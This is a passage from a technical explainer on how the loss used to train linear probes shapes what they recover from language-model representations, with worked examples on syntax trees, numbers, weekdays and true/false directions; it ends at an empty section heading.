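# How the training objective of a linear probe limits the structure it can recover from model representations

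## What a linear probe is and what its training objective decides

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to the internal vectors of a larger neural network. It tests whether a linear map, in the simplest case a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, can recover a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or its place in the sentence's grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, counts probes among the field's most widely used tools.

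Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and called them probes. They compared the probes to thermometers that take readings at many places at once. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two groups that, a year earlier, trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

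Fitting a probe means minimizing a training objective, or loss. The objective determines which features of the vectors the probe has to reproduce, so two probes of the same form, fitted to the same model on the same sentences but with different objectives, can support different conclusions about the model.

### Representations and the linear map

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds two updates to each token's vector. One comes from the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other from a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The vector at any layer is the starting vector plus all the updates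 added so far.

The representation of a word is the vector the model computes for it at a given layer. This vector has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and 1,024 in the larger. If the model splits a word into several tokens, researchers need a rule for getting one vector per word. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, averaged the token vectors, and Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, did the same with newer models.

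These representations depend on context. The sentence "The cat sat on the mat" contains the word "the" twice, and the model computes a different vector for each occurrence. A case-insensitive dictionary with one fixed vector per word would give both occurrences the same vector, so no probe could tell them apart.

When researchers fit a probe, they freeze the model's weights, the numbers it learned in its own training, and adjust only the probe's parameters. Alain and Bengio did this by blocking the probe's training signal from flowing back into the model.

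Barez and colleagues write the standard linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the representation, W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned offset and ŷ is the prediction. The function g usually leaves Wh + b unchanged when the probe predicts a number. To predict a category, the probe usually uses the softmax function as g, which turns Wh + b into probabilities that add up to one.

Researchers restrict probes to linear maps because a sufficiently flexible probe may construct the property out of loosely related signals, in which case its success reflects the probe's flexibility more than the model's representations. However, a linear probe can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly. According to Barez and colleagues, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in space is a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

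### Four separate choices

A probing experiment involves four choices. The target is the property that the researcher labels for each word or pair of words. The form of the map is the number of outputs from the linear step and the fixed formula, if any, applied to them. The loss is the quantity that fitting minimises. The score is the measure that the researcher reports on sentences not used in fitting.

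Any of these four choices can change while the others stay fixed. The loss is easy to overlook. In Belinkov's notation, a probe's performance depends on the probe, the model and the dataset used for each, with no separate symbol for the loss.

Probes with the same target can use different forms of map. To predict how deep a word sits in a grammatical tree, a probe can compute a weighted sum of the entries in the word's representation h, or the squared length of a transformed vector, ‖Bh‖², where B is a learned matrix. Hewitt and Manning chose squared length.

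The loss used to train a probe can also differ from the score used to evaluate it. Alain and Bengio minimised cross-entropy, which rises as the probe gives the correct class a lower probability, but for many of their experiments they reported the error rate, reasoning that this is often what matters in the end. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) changed only the loss, keeping the same linear map, and found that which loss did better depended on the score.

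### One sentence, three sets of labels

Grammar is a good test case because a single analysis of a sentence yields several kinds of label. In a dependency tree, every word except the root, at the top, attaches to another word, called its head. *Dependency Trees & Structural Probes*, a page of Oliver's Notes, uses the example "The cat sat on the mat". The root is "sat", and the words "cat" and "on" attach to it. "The" attaches to "cat", "mat" to "on", and "the" to "mat", so the tree has six words and five edges.

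The depth of a word is the number of edges between it and the root. The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path that joins them. For example, the path from "cat" to "mat" runs through "sat" and "on", so the distance is 3. The table gives both kinds of label and the head of each word.

| Word | Head | Depth | to The | to cat | to sat | to on | to the | to mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
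| The | cat | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| cat | sat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| sat | (root) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| on | sat | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| the | mat | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| mat | on | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher can label the sentence with six depths, fifteen pairwise distances or five edges. The depths carry the least information about the tree, since eight trees fit the same six depths. "The" and "mat" both have depth 2, and each could attach to either "cat" or "on". The second "the", at depth 3, could attach to either "The" or "mat".

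The distances and the edges, by contrast, determine each other. Two words share an edge exactly when their distance is 1, and the distance between any two words is the number of edges on the path between them. Hall Maudslay and colleagues prove this for any tree and add that the order of the distances, from shortest to longest, is enough to recover the tree. Neither set of labels identifies the root, because the distances and edges are the same whichever of the six words is the root.

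The distance between two words in a syntax tree has little to do with how close they are in the sentence. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "store" and "was" are adjacent but four edges apart in the tree, while a single edge connects "chef" and "was".

The labels also depend on a grammatical theory. Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme used in both Hall Maudslay's and Diego-Simón's experiments, attaches "mat" directly to "sat" and "on" to "mat", so "cat" and "mat" are only two edges apart. Changing the annotation scheme therefore changes the distances the probe is trained to predict.

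### From predicted distances to a score

A distance probe predicts fifteen distances for this sentence, one for each pair of words, and they will rarely be whole numbers. To turn them into a tree, researchers compute the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total edge length. Diego-Simón and colleagues use Kruskal's algorithm, which sorts the pairs from shortest to longest and links each pair unless the link would close a loop, until all the words are in one tree.

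The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of correct edges that appear in the resulting tree. The score does not depend on which of the two connected words is the head ("undirected") or on the type of relation between them, such as subject or object ("unlabelled").

Distance Spearman (DSpr) uses all the distances instead of only the edges. A Spearman correlation ranks the values in each of two lists, giving tied values their average rank, and then correlates the ranks. It is 1 when the lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. Hewitt and Manning, who introduced DSpr, compute the Spearman correlation between each word's predicted and true distances to the other words. They average the results over sentences of equal length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

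Two invented predictions for the cat sentence have the same DSpr but different UUAS. The first probe predicts how many positions apart two words are in the text. Its minimum spanning tree is the chain from left to right, which joins "on" to "the" where the correct tree joins "on" to "mat". It therefore finds four of the five edges, a UUAS of 80%. The second probe predicts 1 for every pair of words that shares an edge and 10 for every other pair. It recovers the whole tree, a UUAS of 100%, although its predictions don't distinguish words two edges apart from words five edges apart. Both predictions have a DSpr of 0.84, leaving out each word's distance to itself.

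The left-to-right chain scores unusually well on this sentence because the sentence's tree is nearly a chain already. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with hand-made grammatical analyses, Hewitt and Manning measured a UUAS of 48.9% and a DSpr of 0.58 for the chain. The two scores can also rank the layers of a real model differently. In the same experiments, layer 15 of the larger BERT had the higher UUAS (82.5% against 81.7%) and layer 16 the higher DSpr (0.87 against 0.86). These gaps are small, but a claim about which layer makes syntax easiest to recover still has to specify the score.

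### What a loss leaves undetermined

A loss does not determine anything that can change without affecting its value. If two sets of predictions give the same loss, minimizing it does not favor either one, and the difference between them does not come from the labels.

Depth is the simplest case. A regression loss compares each predicted value with its label, so a probe that fits the cat sentence perfectly must output 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, 2 in word order. Adding 1 to every output increases the loss. A ranking loss counts only the pairs of words in the wrong order, so adding 1 to every output, doubling them all or squaring them all leaves it unchanged, because these operations preserve the order.

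Pairwise distances leave a different kind of freedom. The predicted squared distance between words i and j is ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖². Let Q be any rotation or reflection, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and replace B by QB:

‖QB(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀBᵀQᵀQB(hᵢ − hⱼ) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Rotating the mapped points preserves every distance between them, so the loss does not change. Shifting all the points by the same vector does not change the loss either, because the shift cancels when one point is subtracted from another. The individual coordinates of the mapped points therefore have no meaning on their own, and a distance loss does not determine an origin from which to measure depth.

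The table sets out the main types of loss in their pure form.

| Loss | What a perfect fit fixes | What can change at no cost | In the cat sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | The value for each word | Nothing in the predictions | Depths must come out exactly |
| Ranking | The order of the words | The values and the gaps between them | "the" may come out at 4 or at 400, if it stays deepest |
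| Classification | The side of a boundary on which each word falls | Positions within a side | "cat" and "mat" may lie anywhere on the noun side |
| Pairwise distance | The layout of the mapped points | Rotation, reflection and shift of the whole layout | All 15 distances come out, but no root |
| Tree | Which tree is shortest | Any distances that keep the correct tree shortest | 1 for edges and 10 elsewhere is as good as the true distances |

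The losses used in practice also depend on how far a word is from the boundary. Cross-entropy, for example, keeps falling as a correctly classified word moves further away, so it influences the positions of words on each side of the boundary. But the label "noun" contains no information about which of two nouns should lie further out, so any order among the nouns comes from the geometry of the representations and the shape of the loss.

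Probes also rarely fit every label, and when they can't, the loss determines which errors are penalized least. A sentence of n words has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n − 1 edges, so edges make up 2/n of the pairs, which is a third in the cat sentence and 8% in a sentence of 25 words. Hewitt and Manning's distance loss adds up the absolute error over all pairs. An error of one step between words ten edges apart adds as much to the loss as the same error between a word and its head, though the second is far more likely to damage the spanning tree. A probe can therefore lower the loss by improving distances that have little effect on UUAS.

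The model may still represent information that the probe's training objective leaves undetermined. For example, if a probe fitted with a tree loss outputs only 1s and 10s, the representations may still contain finely graded distances that the loss did not require the probe to reproduce. To test for these distances, a researcher has to fit another probe with a loss that depends on them.

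## Regression and ranking losses: recovering a value or an order

A researcher can fit the same linear probe to predict a word's depth or a number's size using either a regression loss, which targets the values, or a ranking loss, which targets only their order.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is a common way to fit a linear probe to numerical labels. For representations h₁, …, hₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, it finds the weights w and the offset b that minimize

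Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength, λ. This loss has an exact solution. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the representations and y the list of labels, after subtracting the average of each column of X and the average label. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives XᵀXw + λw = Xᵀy, so

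w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The offset b then makes the average prediction equal the average label.

The penalty matters because representations often have more entries than the researcher has labeled examples. With 4,096 entries and 1,000 examples, many weight vectors typically minimize squared error by fitting the labels perfectly, and adding the penalty leaves a single best one. The penalty also favors directions along which the representations vary a lot. If s² is the sum of squares of the centered representations along one of their principal directions, ridge regression multiplies the fit along that direction by s²/(s² + λ). With λ = 10, this keeps 99% of the fit where s² is 1,000 but only 9% where s² is 1. The penalty can therefore make a property look weak when the model stores it in a direction of small variation.

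### Mean or median

Suppose three words have identical representations but depths of 1, 1 and 4. The probe has to predict the same depth for all three. Squared error is smallest when it predicts the mean, 2, and absolute error is smallest when it predicts the median, 1. In general, without a penalty, a probe that could compute any function of the representation would minimize squared error by predicting the mean label of all items with that representation, and absolute error by predicting the median. A linear probe can only approximate these functions with a weighted sum.

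The scale of the labels also affects the mean. If a probe can't distinguish 10 from 1,000, squared error leads it to predict 505. With logarithms as labels, it predicts the average logarithm, which corresponds to 100. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) defines the best probe as the one with the smallest absolute error, and uses log₂ of the number as the target for numerical stability. An error of 1 on that scale is a factor of 2, whether the number is 8 or 8 million.

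Absolute and squared error can also rank methods differently when researchers use them as scores. Shkolnikov (2026) used Gemma 3, a model that processes both images and text, to predict the joint angles of hands in photographs, either with a linear probe or by fine-tuning the model to write out the angles. The written answers had a slightly lower mean absolute error (6.51° against 6.59°) but a lower R² (0.400 against 0.505). R², the share of the variance in the labels that the predictions account for, depends on squared error, so the 6.4% of written answers that missed by more than 20° lowered it.

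### One target, one direction

A probe with a single output depends only on the component of the representation along w. A representation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing the prediction, so two words with the same predicted depth may lie far apart. For any two items,

|ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

A difference between two predictions sets a minimum distance between the representations but no maximum, because the prediction depends on only one direction in the representation. In a representation with 768 entries, the loss does not constrain the other 767 dimensions.

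Representations can vary a lot outside the directions a probe uses, as Shkolnikov's comparison of image models illustrates. Ridge probes predicted five angles, one per finger, and reached an R² of about 0.55 on five of the models. Two of these five, SigLIP 2 and CLIP, had a similarity of only 0.41 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two sets of representations have the same geometry apart from rotation and scale. Across 28 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the difference in probe accuracy was only 0.03. Shkolnikov points out that this may be partly because the probes predict five numbers from 1,024, which many different projections can do equally well.

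The training data can fail to determine which direction a probe learns. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained probes on the language model Mistral-7B to predict the logarithm of a number written in either ordinary notation, such as 580, or scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². A probe trained on both notations reached an R² above 0.998, so at least one layer has a direction that works for both. But a probe trained only on ordinary notation reached an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and the reverse test gave 0.34. Neither single-notation training set favored a shared direction over one specific to that notation.

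### Ranking losses

A ranking loss gives each item a score, s = w·h, and compares the scores of two items. If u should rank above v, a common form of the loss is

softplus(−(s_u − s_v)) = log(1 + e^−(s_u − s_v))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when u is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when u is behind by 2. Counting the pairs in the wrong order would give an optimizer no gradient, so softplus serves as a smooth substitute.

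The loss keeps falling as the scores of a correctly ordered pair move further apart. If the probe orders every pair correctly, doubling all the weights lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights is best. The scale of the scores then depends on a weight penalty or on when training stops. An offset b would have no effect, since it cancels in s_u − s_v.

The ranking loss uses the labels only to determine which item of each pair ranks higher, so any order-preserving change of the labels leaves the training task the same. For the numbers 10, 100 and 1,000, a ranking probe has the same task whether the labels are the numbers, their logarithms or their squares, while a regression probe has a different task for each. If the researcher uses only pairs whose labels are exactly one step apart, the task stays the same only if the new labels also select the same pairs.

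Items with equal labels form no pair, so the loss doesn't affect their relative scores. In the cat sentence, a ranking probe may give "cat" and "on" very different scores, as long as both fall between the score of "sat" and those of the deeper words.

### Perfect order with uneven steps

Suppose a model encodes depth along a single direction, but with uneven steps. Words at depths 0, 1 and 2 lie at positions 0, 1 and 2, while a word at depth 3 lies at position 10. The table gives the best predictions for the cat sentence from regression without a ridge penalty.

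| Words | Depth | Position in the representation | Regression prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| cat, on | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| The, mat | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| the | 3 | 10 | 3.24 |

The best-fitting line puts the predictions in the correct order, but its squared errors still add up to 1.70. Rounding the predictions to the nearest whole number would put five of the six words at depth 1. A ranking probe can avoid this problem by using the position as the score. Multiplying that score by 10 reduces the total loss over all pairs one level apart to about 0.0003.

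If the fourth position were 3 instead of 10, regression would fit perfectly, and the ranking probe would still order every pair correctly. So only regression distinguishes a model that encodes depth in equal steps from one that encodes only the order. But in a real representation, the regression probe can combine many directions, and some combination may even out the steps. If error remains on new sentences, the fitted probe didn't find such a combination.

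### Accurate values in the wrong order

Low regression error does not guarantee a correct order, because two labels may be closer together than the typical error. R² compares the errors with the spread of all the labels, so it can be close to 1 even when the probe can't order neighboring values.

Yuchi and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" and used regression probes to predict the logarithm of each number. Comparing the two predictions identified the larger number less reliably when the numbers differed by less than a factor of 2, and no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15%.

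Linear classifiers trained directly on which number was larger exceeded 95% accuracy in the higher layers. They were also less accurate for close pairs, but generally outperformed comparing the regression probes' predicted values, by a wide margin in four of the seven models. The two methods differed in their inputs as well as their losses. The regression probes used the vectors at the two numbers, while the classifiers used the vector at the end of the question, where the model has already processed both numbers.

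A second regression probe allows a closer comparison because it used the same vector as the classifier. It predicted log₂(a/b), which is positive when a is larger. In three models, the sign of this prediction was about as accurate as the classifier. In the other four, the classifier was much more reliable for close pairs, so the vector contained information about which number was larger that the regression probe did not recover. Squared error penalizes an error of 0.1 equally whether or not it changes the sign, while the classifier's loss depends on which side of the boundary the prediction falls.

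### Three losses for depth in reasoning graphs

*LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He et al., 2026) compares ranking, regression and classification on the same target. It represents multi-step reasoning problems as directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which each node is a statement and arrows run from premises to conclusions without forming a loop.

Each problem in their main dataset, ProofWriter, is a short list of facts and rules with a query to prove or disprove. In one problem, Fiona is cold and the query is "Fiona is nice". The rules are that cold people are green, green people are young, people who are both green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are both green and red are nice. The proof therefore starts from Fiona being cold and derives that she is green, then young, smart, red and finally nice.

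To compute depth, Zhong and colleagues count the steps on the longest path from a statement to the final answer and subtract this from the largest such count in the graph. In the example, "Fiona is cold" has depth 0, "Fiona is green" has depth 1 and "Fiona is nice" has depth 5. They use the longest path because "green" also has a direct arrow to "nice", so the shortest path would put it one step from the answer. But the answer also requires "red", which comes three steps after "green" in the proof.

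For each node, the model received the full list of facts and rules followed by the node's statement, but no worked solution. The researchers averaged the vectors of the statement's tokens at each layer and trained a probe on the result. The depth probe was a single weighted sum without an offset. Its main training objective was the softplus ranking loss, applied to pairs of nodes from the same graph whose depths differ by 1. If every such pair is in the correct order, the whole graph is too, because every depth between the lowest and the highest has at least one node.

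With this loss, the probe ordered depths best in the middle layers of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, peaking around layer 25 of 40. The score was the Spearman correlation for each graph, averaged over graphs. It fell sharply when the model received the statement without the facts and rules, or when the probe used word counts instead of the model's vectors. Shuffling the depth labels reduced it almost to zero. These controls indicate that the probe relied on the model's processing of the whole problem. The layer pattern was similar on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The study also trained probes for the distance between two nodes and for adjacency (whether an arrow connects them).

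Zhong and colleagues then trained depth probes on Qwen3-14B with two other losses. The regression probe had the same form as the ranking probe but minimized squared error. The classification probe treated depths 0 to 5 as separate classes and minimized cross-entropy. They compared the probes by Spearman correlation and by accuracy in finding the sink, the node for the final answer and therefore the deepest in the graph.

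All three losses showed broadly the same pattern: depth became easier to recover through the early layers, and recovery peaked in the middle layers. Ranking and regression ordered the nodes well, and ranking was steadier in the last layers. Classification was consistently worse at finding the sink and varied more from layer to layer.

Ranking is probably steady because it compares only nodes from the same graph. If the text of a problem shifts the scores of all its nodes by the same amount, neither the ranking loss nor the per-graph Spearman correlation changes. Regression has to predict the same number for depth 3 in every problem, so its loss penalizes such shifts even though they don't affect the correlation.

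The classifier is weak for a different reason: cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. If the correct depth is 3 and the probe gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 goes to depth 2 or depth 0. Under squared error, a prediction of 2 has a loss of 1 and a prediction of 0 has a loss of 9. Swapping class labels throughout the dataset would not change the classifier's task, because each class has its own weights and the probe could swap those too. The classes may still end up in order, but only if the representations themselves produce that order.

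Zhong and colleagues conclude that dividing depth into classes discards useful information about order. The comparison supports this, although the probes differ in more than their loss. The classifier has a weight vector for each depth, while the other probes have only one. It also outputs only the most probable class, so several nodes can tie for deepest, which makes the sink harder to identify. Averaging the depths, weighted by their probabilities, would break most ties, and a test with that output could show how much of the gap comes from the loss.

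The ranking loss also restricts which other metrics make sense. To compare shallow and deep nodes, Zhong and colleagues report the mean absolute error of the predicted depths. Ranking scores have no fixed zero or unit, so this error is meaningful only for a regression probe or after converting the scores to the depth scale. They don't specify which they used.

### Numbers as waves

Ranking and regression probes with one output can recover a value only if it increases along some direction in the representation. A model can also encode a value across several directions, so that the representation doesn't move steadily along any one of them as the value increases.

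Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tested this on the input embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. These are the fixed vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. The researchers compared four probes on models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families:

- **Linear:** a·x + b, fitted by least squares and rounded to the nearest integer.
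- **Log-linear:** exp(a·x + b) − 1, also rounded.
- **Sinusoidal:** (W_out S)ᵀ(W_in x), where S is a fixed table of sine and cosine values for each integer.
- **Binary:** the same formula, with the binary digits of each integer in place of S.

The sinusoidal probe reduces the embedding to 100 numbers, does the same with each candidate integer's sine and cosine values from a fixed table, and chooses the integer with the largest dot product. Each model has only one embedding for 42, so if 42 is in the test set, an ordinary classifier has no example from which to learn the weights for 42. The sinusoidal probe can learn from other integers how embeddings relate to the sine and cosine values, then apply this to 42, whose values are already in the table.

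On integers held out from training, the sinusoidal probe was almost perfect for most models and more accurate than the other three probes. It scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers, so the wave table alone does not produce correct answers. The binary probe has the same form and training objective as the sinusoidal probe, so its lower accuracy indicates that the advantage comes from the waves and not just from using a classifier with more outputs.

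Kadlčík and colleagues present their result as contradicting the claim by Zhu and colleagues that models encode numbers linearly, but the disagreement is narrower than that. The sinusoidal probe is also linear in the embedding x, since it only multiplies x by the matrix W_in and uses the sinusoids to encode the labels. The linear probe that fails has a single output and is scored on recovering the exact integer. With an error of 2%, such a probe estimates 500 well but misses the exact integer by 10. Zhu and colleagues also studied vectors from inside the model, which the surrounding text has already affected.

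One model, OLMo 2 32B, did not fit the pattern. Its embeddings have little wave structure, and the sinusoidal probe performed poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of addition problems and 0.37% of subtraction problems wrong. The probe failed because its fixed waves did not match the embeddings, and the model may well store the numbers in some other form.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the inner layers and to numbers in ordinary text. Its version learns the frequency, height and starting point of each wave. Across six models, both sinusoidal probes identified the correct number more than 80% of the time in nearly all tests. The weaker results were mostly in the first and last layers.

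They also compared sinusoidal probes with the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's eventual output. For long numbers split over several tokens, they tried to recover earlier pieces of the number from the vector of the last piece. A sinusoidal probe recovered the immediately preceding piece 99% of the time in a small Llama model. The tuned lens recovered pieces at most two positions back, and only about half the time. Its training objective explains much of this gap, because information about an earlier piece lowers the tuned lens's loss only if it helps predict the output.

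### Weekdays on a circle

Days of the week are a smaller example of the same problem. Suppose a model places the seven days at equal intervals around a circle, and a researcher labels them from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The table gives the predictions of the single-output linear probe that minimizes squared error.

| Day | Label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.75 |
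| Wednesday | 2 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.00 |

The R² is 0.66, even though each day has its own point on the circle. A ranking loss would not help, because the projection onto any single direction rises along one side of the circle and falls along the other. A probe with two outputs, one for each coordinate, recovers all seven days without error.

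Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind for weekdays and months in several language models. Their circular probe is still a regression with squared error, but its target is a point instead of a number. For day α, the probe P minimizes

Σ ‖P h′ − (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))‖²

where h′ is the representation after reduction to its five main directions of variation. The reduction guards against overfitting. With enough dimensions, a linear map can send almost any seven points to a circle, so a circular output is weak evidence by itself. The stronger evidence is that Engels and colleagues also found the circles without weekday labels, by grouping features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks representations down into many rarely active parts.

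They then tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they replaced the circular coordinates of one day with those of another and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector.

Štefánik and colleagues tested the circular pattern by leaving out one item at a time. After training on six days, their probe had to identify the seventh. It succeeded for six of the seven days in every model, and for eleven of the twelve months. The probe always missed the first item in the list, Monday or January. When the researchers reversed the list, it missed Sunday or December instead. This points to a flaw in how the probe handles the value zero.

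A circular probe also requires the researcher to choose the circle in advance. Modell (2026), *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, treats the shape as unknown and learns two maps. One maps the concept's value to a point, and the other, which is linear, maps the representation to the same point. The linear map therefore recovers a subspace instead of a single direction.

The circular loss uses only seven labels, so it contains no information about the arcs between the days. Engels and colleagues looked for evidence about these arcs by adding times of day to the text. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Tuesday" moved the representation toward Monday and "very late" moved it toward Wednesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

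In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts but found them small. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then changed the representation of the day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the hour the model predicted next. Moving the representation up to halfway toward a neighboring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the plane of the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours.

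## Classification losses: which direction a probe finds

Classification probes learn from labels that name a group, such as true or false. With two classes, a linear probe computes the score w·h + b from an item's representation h and assigns the item to a class according to the sign of the score. Different training objectives can produce very different directions w from the same representations and labels. This matters because researchers often interpret w as the direction in which the model represents the labeled property.

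### Three objectives for the same labels

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the averages of a model's representations of true and false statements, and let δ = μ₊ − μ₋. Let Σ be the covariance matrix within each class, which describes how much each entry of the representation varies and how the entries vary together.

The simplest probe sets its weight vector w equal to δ, the difference between the two class means. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this mass-mean probing. It requires no optimization, but among all vectors of length 1, the one along δ maximizes the gap between the two classes' average scores. This objective ignores how much the scores vary within each class.

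Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) accounts for that variation by maximizing the squared gap divided by the variance of the scores within a class, (w·δ)² / wᵀΣw. The solutions are the nonzero multiples of Σ⁻¹δ.

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and minimizes cross-entropy. Misclassified items and items near the boundary affect w the most.

If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction as LDA. In the log of the ratio between the two class probabilities, the quadratic terms cancel, which leaves

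log [P(true | h) / P(false | h)] = δᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

Logistic regression models the log-odds between two classes as w·h + b, where h is the representation. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ and their means differ by δ, its best fit is w = Σ⁻¹δ, which is also the direction that linear discriminant analysis finds. The two methods can disagree when the classes have other shapes or the sample is small.

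### A better classifier in a different direction

Suppose each representation has two entries and δ = (1, 0), so the classes differ on average only in the first entry. Within each class, both entries have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Then

Σ⁻¹δ = (1/0.19) × (1, −0.9)

This direction is 42° away from the mean difference. The second entry is useful because it shares most of its variation with the first. If a true statement has an unusually low first entry, its second entry tends to be low too, so subtracting 0.9 times the second entry cancels much of the variation in the first. The variance of the score within a class falls from 1 to 1 + 0.81 − 2(0.9)(0.9) = 0.19, while the gap between the class averages stays at 1.

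If the classes are normally distributed and equal in size, and the threshold is halfway between their averages, accuracy is Φ(gap / 2s), where s is the standard deviation of the score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy is Φ(0.5), or 69%, for the mean-difference direction and Φ(1.15), or 87%, for the LDA direction.

The better classifier therefore gives substantial weight to an entry that has the same average in both classes. If the model stored that entry at half the size, its weight would double to −1.8, larger in magnitude than the weight on the first entry. A researcher who ranked entries by the magnitude of their weights would then put the entry with equal class averages at the top.

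Penalizing large weights moves the probe from the LDA direction toward the mean difference. Suppose the researcher labels the classes 1 and 0 and fits ridge regression to n examples, half from each class. The solution is proportional to (Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹δ, which is the LDA direction when λ = 0 and approaches the mean difference as λ grows.

| Objective | Direction | Angle from mean difference | Accuracy |
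|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% |
| Ridge regression, λ = n | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 79% |
| LDA, or ridge regression with λ = 0 | (1, −0.9) | 42° | 87% |

Logistic regression behaves similarly. If its weights start at zero, it initially gives every item a probability of one half, and with equal classes the first gradient step points exactly along the mean difference. Later steps rotate the direction away from the mean difference, but stopping early or using a strong penalty keeps it closer.

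Researchers often choose the penalty that gives the best predictive accuracy. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with inserted, deleted or shuffled tokens. They added α‖w‖² to the cross-entropy and tuned α on held-out sentences. This is sensible for building a grammar detector, but it selects a direction by how well it predicts, not by how closely it matches the difference between the classes.

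They also tried penalizing the absolute values of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. Probes restricted to the about ten entries (0.01%) that this penalty selected still worked well on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. But probes restricted to random entries also had some success, so the model doesn't store this information only in the selected entries.

### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) addresses the same problem in brain recordings. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a mental process originates, and a classifier's weights don't show this directly.

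They distinguish a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. In the example, (1, −0.9) is a filter and (1, 0) is the corresponding pattern. The filter's second weight is large because it cancels variation, while the pattern's second entry is zero because the classes do not differ in that coordinate.

Researchers can compute the pattern from the filter. For a probe with one output, it is

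a = Σₕw / Var(w·h)

where Σₕ is the covariance of all the representations, with both classes combined. Dividing by the variance changes only the length of a. With classes of equal size, the class difference adds 0.25 to the variance of the first entry, so for the LDA filter

Σₕw = (1.25 − 0.9 × 0.9, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.44, 0)

The result points along the mean difference. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applied the same formula to LDA classifiers to find out which brain areas contributed to the classifiers' decisions.

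A researcher who wants to detect false statements needs a good filter, while one who wants to know how representations of true and false statements differ needs the pattern. Neither direction necessarily isolates truth. For example, if the true statements in a dataset are also longer on average, the mean difference includes the effect of length.

### Perfectly separable classes

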